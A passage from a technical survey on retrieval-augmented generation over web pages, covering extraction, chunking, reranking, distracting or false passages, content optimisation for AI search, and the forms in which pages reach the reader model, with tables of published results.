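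When Hua and colleagues copied a table's labels into every chunk for ranking, the labels pushed more evidence out of the top three than they brought in, perhaps because they made every chunk of the table look relevant. The researchers had more success rebuilding single rows with their labels after the search.

### Whether cleaning helps keyword search

BM25, the usual formula for word matching, gives more weight to rare words and lowers the scores of long documents. If a menu puts "Pools" on every page of the council's site, the word no longer helps to tell those pages apart. But boilerplate that lengthens every page equally has little effect on the length penalty, because BM25 compares each document's length with the average.

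In the most direct test of cleaning, Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (*Web2Text*, 2018) indexed the raw pages of ClueWeb12, a crawl of 733 million pages, and then the output of each of seven extractors. They ran 50 queries from a search-engine competition on each index. The table gives nDCG for the better of their two word-based ranking methods. The last column gives the share of content each extractor kept in a separate test on 148 pages.

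| Text in the index | nDCG | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Web2Text | 0.578 | 0.90 |
| CRF | 0.543 | 0.81 |
| Boilerpipe, default | 0.462 | 0.74 |
| Raw pages | 0.459 | (all) |
| BTE | 0.435 | 0.84 |
| Boilerpipe, article setting | 0.433 | 0.50 |
| Unfluff | 0.428 | 0.51 |
| Boilerpipe, largest block | 0.417 | 0.33 |

Good cleaning helped considerably, but four of the seven extractors did worse than no cleaning. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to the extractors cutting too much content. That explains three of the four but not BTE, which kept more content than Boilerpipe's default setting and still scored lower. The pages date from 2012 and the search returned whole pages, so these gaps may be a different size in current systems that search chunks.

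Keyword search also works better than embeddings on some large collections. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions about the documents of a fictional company. As they added background documents, increasing the total from 1,144 to 511,959, the answer score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with BM25 and from 58.1 to 29.9 with embeddings. Each added document can contribute unhelpful chunks that rank above the useful ones. The documents were wiki pages, emails and tickets rather than web pages, and the questions were generated from such documents, which may favour keyword search.

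### Chunk size and cleverer ways to cut

A small chunk holds less unrelated text, so its vector represents a single fact better. It is also more likely to leave out the heading or the sentence that gives the fact its meaning, and it adds to the number of competing chunks. The best size therefore depends on the documents. Dinzinger and colleagues compared embedding whole documents with embedding fixed windows, using the Jina v3 model:

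| Collection | Average tokens | Whole document | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical abstracts) | 318 | 77.7 | 73.0 |
| MS MARCO web documents | 1,605 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Passages with unrelated padding | 2,106 | 22.9 | 44.5 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 74,844 | 34.3 | 74.0 |

Splitting documents into chunks made results worse for short documents and better for long ones. Hua and colleagues found that splitting Wikipedia into chunks of 512 tokens instead of 1,024 made the index 73 per cent larger. It also led to 1.4 to 2.7 fewer correct answers per hundred questions when the language model received 3,000 tokens or more, even though the total amount of text was the same.

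Semantic chunking is meant to cut in better places, starting a new chunk where neighbouring sentences differ in meaning. Late chunking is meant to keep more context. It runs the whole document through the embedding model and then averages the token vectors within each chunk, so that each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text. On the padded passages, semantic chunking scored 34.4 and late chunking 41.6, both below the 44.5 of fixed windows. Perfect cuts around the original passage scored 78.6. On a real page, content is separated from unrelated text largely by the extractor, and the HTML marks the border between them better than the plain text does.

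*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave similar results. It compared eight chunking methods using three embedding models. In a collection of a million web documents, fixed windows put 54 to 57 per cent of the relevant documents among the first 100 results, depending on the model. The figure was 48 to 51 per cent for late chunking and 47 to 52 per cent for semantic chunking. Putting the page's title at the start of each chunk takes almost no extra work and often improved the order of the top ten results.

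Contextual chunking, in which a language model writes an introduction for every chunk, rarely did better than the simple methods and is much slower. At 100 generated tokens a second, it processed 0.26 documents a second, so a live system would need about 38 seconds to prepare ten pages. At 2,000 tokens a second, it would need about two seconds.

By contrast, *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that late chunking consistently beat ordinary chunking on standard search benchmarks. Document length may explain part of the conflict. In Dinzinger and colleagues' experiments, late chunking also beat fixed windows on four collections of short documents and lost only on the long ones. In Hua and colleagues' system, which has a reranker, late chunking changed accuracy by 0.05 points.

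### What a reranker recovers

A reranker scores a chunk from its full text rather than from a vector made in advance, so one relevant sentence can raise the score even if the rest of the chunk is about something else. The model has to run separately for every pair of question and chunk, so systems rerank only a few dozen candidates.

Reranking the first 50 candidates from the *PIXELRAG* text index helped Hua and colleagues on all three of their question sets, not only on SimpleQA, and reranking the screenshots helped too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

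| Question set | Text | Text, reranked | Screenshots | Screenshots, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.2 | 62.7 | 57.1 | 62.3 |
| NQ-Tables | 37.1 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| SimpleQA | 68.3 | 80.1 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Reranking added 9 to 12 points to the text system, more than the original lead of screenshots over text. The chunks responsible for the gain were already in the index, ranked between fourth and fiftieth. Screenshots still led by 2.6 points on SimpleQA, so most of their advantage came from better ranking rather than from text the extractor lost.

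Changes to the first search matter little once a reranker is in place. Hua and colleagues tried six alternatives, including rewriting the question with a language model, and accuracy changed by −1.0 to +0.9 points. Adding the page title to each chunk increased the number of questions with the evidence in the top three by 66 out of 3,718.

A reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, which is a serious limit for an index of millions of chunks but a small one for a live system. Pages in Tan and colleagues' experiments averaged about 4,000 tokens after cleaning, and ten pages of that length make about 40 chunks of 1,024 tokens. The system can rerank all of them without an embedding search, which avoids the dilution described above.

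Giving the reader model more chunks recovers only part of the evidence that a reranker ranks below the top three. When Hua and colleagues gave the reader 12,000 tokens instead of 3,000, accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

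## Reading a context that contains irrelevant text

Each extra chunk in the context may hold missing evidence, but most don't. The extra text can draw the model towards a different answer when it already has the evidence, or lead it to answer when it lacks the evidence and should decline.

The effect also depends on what the extra text is about. Besides the council's own page, the context for the Marlow Road question might contain:

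- random text, such as a recipe or a cookie notice;
- a related distractor, such as the closing times of another pool in the same city;
- a false, outdated or conflicting page, such as a visitors' guide with last year's hours.

Random text has little effect on a language model's answers when the context also contains the evidence. Text that is related to the question but doesn't help answer it misleads some models far more than others. Pages containing false information often mislead even strong models, and cleaning the text does not prevent this.

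### Random text

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rethinking Relevance* that adding random Wikipedia documents to the context could raise accuracy by 35 per cent. This result came from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on questions from Natural Questions. The model answered 18.7 per cent correctly with four retrieved documents and 25.3 per cent with 15 random documents added. The gain was 6.6 percentage points from a low starting score.

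Even then, with one retrieved document, adding one, two, three or five random ones lowered accuracy from 16.2 per cent to between 13.0 and 14.6 per cent, and accuracy rose only when eight or more were added.

*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the gain with the original set-up, but it disappeared when the researchers updated the prompt, the model and the output limits to match current practice. These changes also made the reader much more accurate in every retrieval condition. The researchers conclude that the original effect came from an interaction between the prompt, the output limits and the scoring. For example, if a length limit cuts off a reply before it reaches the answer, the reply is scored as wrong, so anything that shortens replies looks like an improvement.

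Research on newer models suggests that random text has a different effect on them, making them more likely to decline to answer. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) examined three open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B. They recorded each model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which is the list of numbers the model uses to predict its next word. They compared the state after the question alone with the state after the question and a document. Random documents shifted the state most, often more than relevant ones did, and the larger the shift, the more often the model declined to answer.

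The table gives Gemma 3's results, as percentages, on trivia questions from TriviaQA with one document in the context. Yeh and Li separated the questions the model could answer without a document from those it could not.

| Document | Could answer alone: right | Wrong | Declined | Could not answer alone: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
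| Related distractor | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

When given a random document, the model declined nearly every question, including those it had answered correctly from memory. The base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, still answered 89.4 per cent of those questions correctly. Instruction training therefore seems to increase refusals, although their number probably also depends on how strictly the prompt requires the model to use the documents.

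When the context held one relevant document and three random ones, the relevant document kept the model's hidden state steady. A consent screen among the fetched pages should therefore do little harm if another page has the answer. If the model receives only the consent screen, it may refuse to answer a question it could have answered without search.

### Related distractors

Related distractors reduced accuracy much more in the 2024 experiments. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B only the passage containing the answer, it answered 56.4 per cent of questions correctly. Adding one document that the search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer cut accuracy to 42.8 per cent, and adding 18 cut it to 37.8 per cent, so the first caused nearly three quarters of the loss.

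Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to output a fixed refusal if it cannot find the answer there. The distracting effect is

DE = 1 − P(refusal | question, passage)

If a model reads another pool's closing times and assigns the refusal a probability of 0.3, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.7. The measure takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. A high score can mean that the passage misled the model, or that the model ignored the instruction and answered from memory, so the researchers use the measure only to compare passages for the same question.

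They then tested whether the measure predicts wrong answers when the evidence is present. Each model answered Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, with a weak distractor added (an effect below 0.2) and with a hard one added (above 0.8). For three sizes of Llama, the table gives the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone and the number of points that each kind of distractor cost:

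| Reader | Correct with gold passage only (%) | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 11 points across all seven models tested. The largest model lost nearly as much as the one with 8 billion parameters. But the researchers appear to have sorted the passages separately for each model, so the table shows how much a hard distractor lowers a model's score, but not how often a model encounters one.

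One example from Amiraz and colleagues suggests that larger models are distracted less often. The question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage included the popular misconception, labeled as such, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B, a small open model, answered with that film. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for that model but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Amiraz and colleagues regard distraction as largely a property of the passage, because different models rank passages in a similar order. The rankings can be similar even if larger models resist most of the passages.

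Researchers had a language model write four kinds of distracting passages. The most distracting kind mentioned a wrong answer and expressed doubt about it, while the least distracting only covered a related topic. The doubtful passages were probably the most distracting because they supply an answer of the right type for the question. The web has plenty of such text, in lists of myths, forum guesses and old rumours.

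Better search returns irrelevant passages that are more distracting. Among retrieved passages without the answer, the higher-ranked ones had larger distracting effects, and adding a reranker raised the average effect in the top positions. An irrelevant passage that ranks highly also tends to distract the language model, since both the ranker and the model respond to its resemblance to the question. Reranking is still worthwhile because it delivers more of the evidence, but when the evidence is not in the index, it delivers the most misleading of the remaining text.

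Irrelevant text also lowers performance on questions that need several documents. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave Flan-T5-XL, a small, older model, every passage it needed and then added one distractor. Performance fell by more than 26 per cent on questions that needed two passages and by about 14 per cent on those that needed three or four. The drop may be larger for two-passage questions because the distractor makes up a larger share of the text.

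### How often strong models lose a correct answer

Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, measured distraction in stronger models with multiple-choice questions about some 2,100 listed companies. Each model first answered without any context. It then answered again with the opening paragraph of another company's Wikipedia article, taken from one of the wrong options. The distraction rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The ranges below, in per cent, cover groups of stock markets that the researchers sorted by how well the model knew their companies:

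| Fact asked for | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 0–2 | 0–31 | 33–79 | 64–80 |
| Industry | 0–4 | 0–4 | 14–40 | 14–35 |
| Headquarters | 0–6 | 1–9 | 4–29 | 27–69 |
| Key people | 1–20 | 7–27 | 10–42 | 44–75 |

GPT-5 almost always ignored the irrelevant paragraph. Its one 20 per cent rate for key people comes from a small group and has a wide margin of error, and the others were 6 per cent or less. With the paragraph added, Claude Sonnet 4 no longer gave most of the founding years it had previously answered correctly.

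Some of the losses come from guessing rather than distraction. The questions had four options and no "I don't know", so a model that guessed was right a quarter of the time and could easily guess differently when asked again. Without context, Claude Sonnet 4 got only 40 to 76 per cent of the founding years right, depending on the group, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But guessing can't explain all the losses. In the group where Claude Sonnet 4 knew about 98 per cent of the headquarters, it still lost 27 per cent of its correct answers when the paragraph was added. GPT-5 lost 1 per cent in the group it knew best.

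Size does not explain the gap between models either, since GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, resisted distraction better than Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 70B. The GPT-5 models reason before they answer, so they have a chance to notice that the paragraph is about a different company. The paper does not report whether Claude Sonnet 4 used its optional reasoning mode. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a builder using a newer model would need to measure its distraction rate directly.

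### Training readers to resist distractors

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on 800 questions with deliberately hard distractors. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 40.3 to 49.4 per cent. Training on ordinary reranked search results raised it to 47.0 per cent.

Most of the advantage came from prompts that did not contain the answer. On those, accuracy was 32.0 per cent after training with hard distractors and 19.9 per cent after training with ordinary results. When the prompt did contain the answer, the model trained with hard distractors scored 59.8 per cent and the one trained with ordinary results scored 63.2 per cent. Training with hard distractors thus made the model better at disregarding passages and answering from memory. That helps with trivia, but not with facts the model has never learned, such as a pool's opening hours.

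Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, made misleading passages by changing the names, places or dates in passages that contained the answer. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on these and on examples of planning how to read the documents before answering. Its factuality score, calculated like CRAG's truthfulness score, rose from 78.4 to 83.8 on average over twelve benchmarks. But it fell from 83 to 71 on FinQA, which asks about financial reports, and from 93 to 89 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. Eleven of the benchmarks had only 100 questions each, so the changes on individual benchmarks are uncertain.

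Elaborate training sets may not be necessary. In *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training in the Era of Powerful LLMs* (2025), a small Llama model trained with three random documents per question averaged 43.8 over four question sets. Training on mixtures that included one or two gold passages gave averages of 43.0 and 42.5.

### When the context lacks the answer

A page can be on the right subject, and even partly useful, without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The pool's timetable alone is relevant but insufficient, because it gives the closing time but not the rule about last entry. The timetable and the rule together are sufficient. Last year's guide is also sufficient if it states a last-entry time, because the answer only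 has to be plausible, not true.

A context that allows several answers is sufficient only if it also shows which one applies. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To label contexts automatically, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient context and one example. Its labels matched human labels in 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. Searching the context for the reference answer matched in 81 per cent, but a live system can't use that method because it has no reference answer. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions that comes with its own passages, Gemini labelled the context insufficient in 55.4 per cent of cases.

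The larger models in the study (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The smaller models (Mistral 3 and Gemma 2) often answered wrongly or declined even when the context was sufficient.

Yeh and Li's results suggest why models answer from insufficient text. Gemma 3 answered 25 to 30 per cent of the questions wrongly when it received a related distractor, but only 1 or 2 per cent when it received a random document. It seems better at detecting that a text is unrelated to the question than at detecting that a text on the right subject lacks the answer. Failed web searches mostly return this second kind of text, which would also explain why CRAG found more wrong answers when models received web text.

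Whether a reader should decline depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. A reader with a probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

CRAG's truthfulness score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one (c = 1), so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains (c = 9), which might suit a pharmacy, the model should be at least 90 per cent sure before answering.

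Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the larger models in the study by Joren and colleagues answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly, either from memory or by combining their own knowledge with a partial clue. The researchers therefore trained a small model to predict whether an answer would be right from the answering model's confidence and the sufficiency label. The system declines when the prediction falls below a threshold the builder sets. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

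This version used a smaller model to judge sufficiency, to save time. The model reads the context in 1,600-token pieces and labels the whole context sufficient if any one piece is. It can therefore miss cases where the evidence is split between two pieces, as might happen if the last-entry rule and the timetable were on different pages.

Training the reader itself to decline worked less well. After fine-tuning, Mistral 3 declined more often but also gave fewer right answers.

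A system that searches the web can also respond to missing evidence by searching again, but it first has to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence. The system in *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) is designed to report these two problems separately, so that it can search again when evidence is missing and discard documents when they conflict.

### Position in the context

Language models in 2023 used text at the start and end of a long input better than text in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". The effect is now small in short contexts. When Iratni and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL five passages, its exact-match score was 0.545 with the relevant passages at the beginning, 0.539 with them in the middle and 0.557 with them at the end. In a later test, sorting the passages so that the most relevant came last changed the score from 0.199 to 0.202.

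Flan-T5-XL is an old model, and five passages are too few to show what happens in a context of 100,000 tokens. But for a system that passes three to ten chunks to the model, their order matters little. Putting the best chunk last, next to the question, is a reasonable default because it takes no extra computation.

### How much text to pass on

More text increases the chance that the context contains the answer, but the benefit soon levels off. Kachuee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B between 0 and 50 web pages for each CRAG question. Going from 5 to 50 pages increased recall by about 25 per cent, to 80 per cent, but the factuality score stopped rising after 10 pages. Hua and colleagues also gained little from giving their reader model more Wikipedia text.

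Figures from two separate experiments give a rough idea of when another chunk is worth adding. When Hua and colleagues supplied evidence that their reader lacked, accuracy on the affected questions rose by about 32 points. For Llama 3.3 70B in the test by Amiraz and colleagues, an irrelevant passage cost 1 point if it was a weak distractor and 6 if it was a hard one. If a chunk has a probability p of carrying the missing evidence, and otherwise costs d points, adding it helps on average when

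32p > d(1 − p), or p > d ÷ (32 + d)

This gives a break-even probability of 3 per cent for weak distractors and about 16 per cent for hard ones. The two experiments used different readers and questions, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The chunk ranked fourth is probably above the break-even point, and the one ranked fortieth probably isn't.

Giving the model fewer passages is only safe if the ranking is good. Iratni and colleagues tried to match the number of passages to each question, such as two passages for a two-step question. Even when they knew the right number for every question, exact match was 0.128, compared with 0.141 for a fixed five passages, because the needed passages often ranked too low to be included. When a language model chose which of the retrieved passages to keep, exact match rose to 0.153.

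Extra passages can also interfere with one another. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) show cases where GPT-4o answered correctly from each of several passages alone but wrongly when given them together. They trained a small network to decide how much text to pass on. It uses only the similarity scores between the question and the passages to select a continuous band of the ranking. The band is narrow when a few passages score far above the rest and wider when none stands out. The network learned to pass less text to open models than to commercial ones, and it outperformed every fixed amount of text, including the full context.

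### Whether long-context models have solved the problem

Many models now accept at least 128,000 tokens, and some accept far more. Some developers therefore argue that they no longer need to select text, because the model can read everything and ignore what it does not need.

Evidence supports this view. Shim and colleagues cite benchmarks in which strong commercial models did better with a full document than with retrieved parts of it. GPT-5's distraction rates of a few per cent also show that a strong model can ignore an irrelevant paragraph almost completely.

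But these studies tested easier conditions than a web search creates. A full novel or financial report is one coherent document that certainly contains the answer, while ten web pages may repeat and contradict one another and may not contain it at all. Havaldar and Santus added a single paragraph, whereas ten pages of median size come to about 230,000 tokens as raw HTML. The models that lost accuracy in longer contexts, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are well behind today's best, so the loss has probably shrunk. These studies do not show how much of it remains at 100,000 tokens of mixed web text.

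Longer contexts also cost more and take longer to process, even when accuracy does not drop. A larger context window does not protect against errors in the pages.

### False and conflicting pages

Havaldar and Santus also tested false text. They took the opening paragraph of an article about another company and replaced that company's name with the name of the company in the question. In their example, the altered Johnson & Johnson paragraph describes Apple as a pharmaceutical company headquartered in New Brunswick, New Jersey.

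GPT-5 had ignored nearly all irrelevant paragraphs, but false paragraphs made it give wrong answers for 59 to 68 per cent of the founding years and 53 to 67 per cent of the industries it had previously got right. Without any context, it had answered at least 93 per cent of the founding-year questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 went wrong on 76 to 87 per cent of the founding years and 86 to 95 per cent of the industries it had got right. It is unclear how obvious the errors in the paragraphs were, because one passage in the paper describes a subtler method in which only the fact in question is false.

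It is hard to say that the models were simply wrong to follow the text, because the prompt told them to use the context if it was helpful, and a system retrieves pages so that newer information can override what the model learned in training. A model that always relies on the page will repeat its errors, but one that always relies on its training will miss changes such as a company moving its headquarters or a pool changing its hours. A model might be expected to identify a claim that Apple makes medicines as false, but it has no such background knowledge about a council pool.

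When one false page competes with true evidence, the damage is smaller but still considerable. Won and colleagues started with sets of documents that contained the answer and changed one document at a time. They wrote the changed documents with a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small reader without special training, on 327 Natural Questions and on 57 medical questions from MedQA:

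| Context | Natural Questions | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Evidence missing | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| One document names a wrong answer | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| One document makes a similar claim about a different subject | 30.0 | 24.6 |
| One document denies the right answer | 54.7 | 49.1 |

On MedQA, one conflicting document cut accuracy from 35.1 to 22.8 per cent, or from 20 right answers to 13. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions. The 8-point fall on the larger set is better evidence that the effect is real.

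The last row shows why accuracy alone can mislead a builder. A document that denies the right answer still contains the right name, as in "the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world". The reader probably copied the name and overlooked the "not", so the scoring counted its answer as correct.

A reranker does not remove false documents. When the researchers mixed their false MedQA documents with 20 retrieved ones, a reranker put those with a wrong answer at an average rank of 2.2 and those with a denial at 1.8, ahead of the true evidence at 3.7. The false documents ranked higher partly because the researchers wrote them to match the question. But a reranker only estimates how well a text matches the question, so it cannot detect false statements.

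### Finding and removing a conflict

A model can handle false text better if it reasons about it explicitly. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes placing retrieved passages inside the model's own reasoning instead of leaving them only in the prompt. This made models more robust to random passages, and the improvement was larger for passages with false facts. The gain was smaller for a model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

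Won and colleagues instead use a separate classifier to check for conflicts before the reader receives the documents. The classifier has 149 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the reader. If it detects misleading text, the system can refuse to answer or repair the set by removing one document at a time and checking again. This repair raised accuracy from 24.7 to 86.7 per cent on 113 questions where the classifier had found a problem in the Google results.

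The method probably works best when several true documents surround one false one, as in this experiment. Removing either of two conflicting pages ends the conflict, so consistency alone is not enough to decide which page to keep. On the live web, most pages on a topic may be wrong. For example, a dozen directories may have copied the pool's old hours while only the council's own page has the new ones. A filter that looks for agreement would then remove the correct page.

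The classifier was also sensitive to the number of documents per question. The researchers trained the system with five, and its overall score on the Google results fell from 0.80 to about 0.67 when they tested it with three or seven.

Refusing more often also has a drawback. On MedQA, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for a competing system. But it answered slightly fewer of the questions that had evidence (86 per cent versus 91) and got fewer of those answers right (46 per cent versus 51).

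Comparing documents in pairs may be a simple improvement. GPT-4o identified the relation between the true document and one other almost perfectly when it saw only those two, but its accuracy fell considerably when it had to judge all five documents at once.

### Pages written to influence the answer

Site owners also rewrite pages so that AI search tools will use them more, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated this in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. For each question, they had a language model explain the difference between the page that an answer drew on most and the page it drew on least. They condensed thousands of these explanations into rules and used the rules to rewrite other pages.

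The rewritten pages gained 36 per cent on average in visibility, a measure of how much of the answer cites a page and how early. The answers did not get worse, partly because the researchers rewarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. Presentation therefore affects how much a model uses a page, even when the facts stay the same. An outdated page written in the same style could likewise gain influence over a correct one.

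The gain depends on the page reaching the reader. Wu and colleagues used five fixed pages for each question, so no search step could drop a page after it was rewritten. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rewrites in a complete system that searched 171,003 web documents, reranked the results and wrote an answer. Rewriting only the body text made pages little more visible in the answers and often made them drop out of the search results. Rewriting the title, description, headings and machine-readable data as well helped to prevent this. Search therefore filters out some optimised text, but less of it when the publisher optimises for every step.

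### Why cleaning does not help with false pages

An extractor removes menus, scripts and notices based on their form, so it can't filter out false sentences, which have the same form as true ones. Extraction may even work better on pages that publishers have optimised than on a council's page, because the optimised pages have tidier text and headings.

Cleaning can also make an outdated page harder to recognise. Dates and notices such as "This page is no longer updated" often appear in headers, footers or banners, which extractors tend to classify as boilerplate. If the extractor drops the line "Winter timetable 2025" from above the pool's opening hours, the reader cannot tell that the table is old.

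A language model can use a document's date if it receives one. In an example from Kachuee and colleagues, a trained model was asked how far the Moon currently is from the Earth. Seven of the documents it received discussed the distance. The model chose one updated on 28 December 2024, twelve days before the date of the question, and gave the date of the update in its answer.

A system should therefore attach each page's address and date to every chunk it takes from the page, as some systems do with the title. The model can then use the council's site over a directory and this year's timetable over last year's, and report conflicts between sources to the user.

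## Choosing the form in which the model reads a page

The Saturday row of the pool's timetable can reach the reader in several forms:

- raw HTML: `<tr><td>Saturday</td><td>08:00</td><td>18:00</td></tr>`
- Markdown: `| Saturday | 08:00 | 18:00 |`
- a row rebuilt with its labels: `Marlow Road Pool > Day: Saturday | Opens: 08:00 | Closes: 18:00`
- a separate fact: `(Marlow Road Pool, Saturday closing time, 18:00)`
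- a screenshot of the table

All five forms contain the closing time, but they differ in length, how much of the table's structure they keep, and how much work the system does before the reader starts. With any of them, the system can pass on the whole page or only the parts relevant to the question. Published comparisons often change both the form and the selection, and much of the gain that researchers credit to a form comes from better selection.

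### Raw HTML

Raw HTML loses nothing from the page, but models answer poorly from it. Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 400 questions from each question set, giving it up to 128,000 tokens of web pages found through Bing, in four forms. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the scores are the percentage of replies that contain a correct answer, and for HotpotQA, the percentage that match it exactly.

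| Form | Tokens kept | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 100% | 46.8 | 28.0 | 81.5 |
| Markdown | 9.7% | 57.0 | 39.0 | 92.0 |
| Cleaned HTML | 5.9% | 58.0 | 42.3 | 95.0 |
| Plain text | 3.3% | 59.8 | 41.0 | 93.5 |

Raw HTML scored 12 or 13 points below plain text. Raw pages averaged 80,000 tokens, so only one or two fit in the context window, and the model never received most of the search results. Plain text, cleaned HTML and Markdown scored within about three points of one another, or 13 questions out of 400. Markdown took more tokens than cleaned HTML, probably because the converter kept every link's address.

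Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the markup alone. They used a program to replace each text chunk their search returned with the HTML of the matching part of the Wikipedia article. The model's average context grew 3.8-fold, from 7,601 characters to 28,941. Its accuracy fell from 71.6 to 59.8 per cent on SimpleQA, and from 59.0 to 56.6 per cent on a set of news questions.

The HTML and plain-text scores in this comparison seem to come from different readers. The appendix lists Qwen3-VL-4B as the reader for HTML, but the plain-text scores belong to Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of similar size. With plain text, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.0 on SimpleQA and 55.9 on the news questions. When Qwen3-VL-4B read both formats, HTML scored about 9 points lower than plain text on SimpleQA and no lower on news.

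Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to tags using up the reader's token budget. But 28,941 characters come to perhaps 15,000 tokens at most, and the reader accepted 65,000, so the tags can rarely have pushed evidence out. More likely, a small model is worse at finding a fact among tags.

They also built a complete HTML system. It cut articles at section and table boundaries, repeated the header row in each piece of a long table, and indexed the pieces with their tags. On Natural Questions, it found the right article slightly more often than the text system, but its accuracy was 26.5 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for the text system. On NQ-Tables, its accuracy was 18.4 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent.

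These drops are too large to accept as reported. Wang and colleagues say they used Qwen3.5-4B as the reader, yet that model scored 30.4 on Natural Questions with no retrieved text. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 29.4 on Natural Questions and 21.9 on NQ-Tables with plain text. If Qwen3-VL-4B also produced the HTML scores, the true loss is about 3 points on each set. Rerunning the comparison with the same model reading both HTML and plain text would settle how large the loss is.

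All these readers had about 4 billion parameters. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared HTML with flattened text, which keeps all the words but none of the tags. The pages held tables and lists of attributes, and earlier researchers had already removed the menus and advertisements. On these clean pages, tags made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 94.0 per cent with HTML and 94.7 with flattened text. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.2 with HTML and 72.6 with flattened text.

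### Plain text, with or without the menu

Plain text takes the fewest tokens, but the extractor that produces it may drop the answer. Sun and colleagues collected complete pages from 139 websites. The HTML averaged 110,000 tokens, and 29 per cent of the pages were too long for a 128,000-token context window. Extracting the text with Trafilatura cut the average to 6,000 tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 51.8 per cent of the questions correctly from the text Trafilatura extracted and 75.9 per cent from the flattened pages, which still contained every menu and footer. On these pages, extra text hurt the model's accuracy much less than missing text did.

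The gap would be smaller on ordinary articles, because Sun and colleagues wrote the questions about tables, attribute lists and similar layouts, which extractors often mistake for boilerplate. They also made the set harder by removing every question that all seven test models answered correctly. For a council's timetable or a shop's specifications, flattened text is a sensible fallback when the extractor returns little.

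### Pruned HTML

HtmlRAG, the system that Tan and colleagues designed, keeps the tags but shortens the pages in three stages. For 20 pages, the token counts are roughly as follows:

1. A program deletes styles, scripts, comments and long attributes. It also removes empty tags and merges tags that only wrap one another, so `<div><div><p>text</p></div></div>` becomes `<p>text</p>`. This reduces 1.6 million tokens to 135,000.
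2. The program joins the pages into one tree and merges small neighbouring elements into blocks of up to 256 words. An embedding model compares each block with the question, and the program deletes the least similar blocks until 8,000 tokens remain.
3. The program divides what is left into blocks of up to 128 words. A small language model scores them all in view of one another, and the program again deletes the lowest until 4,000 tokens remain.

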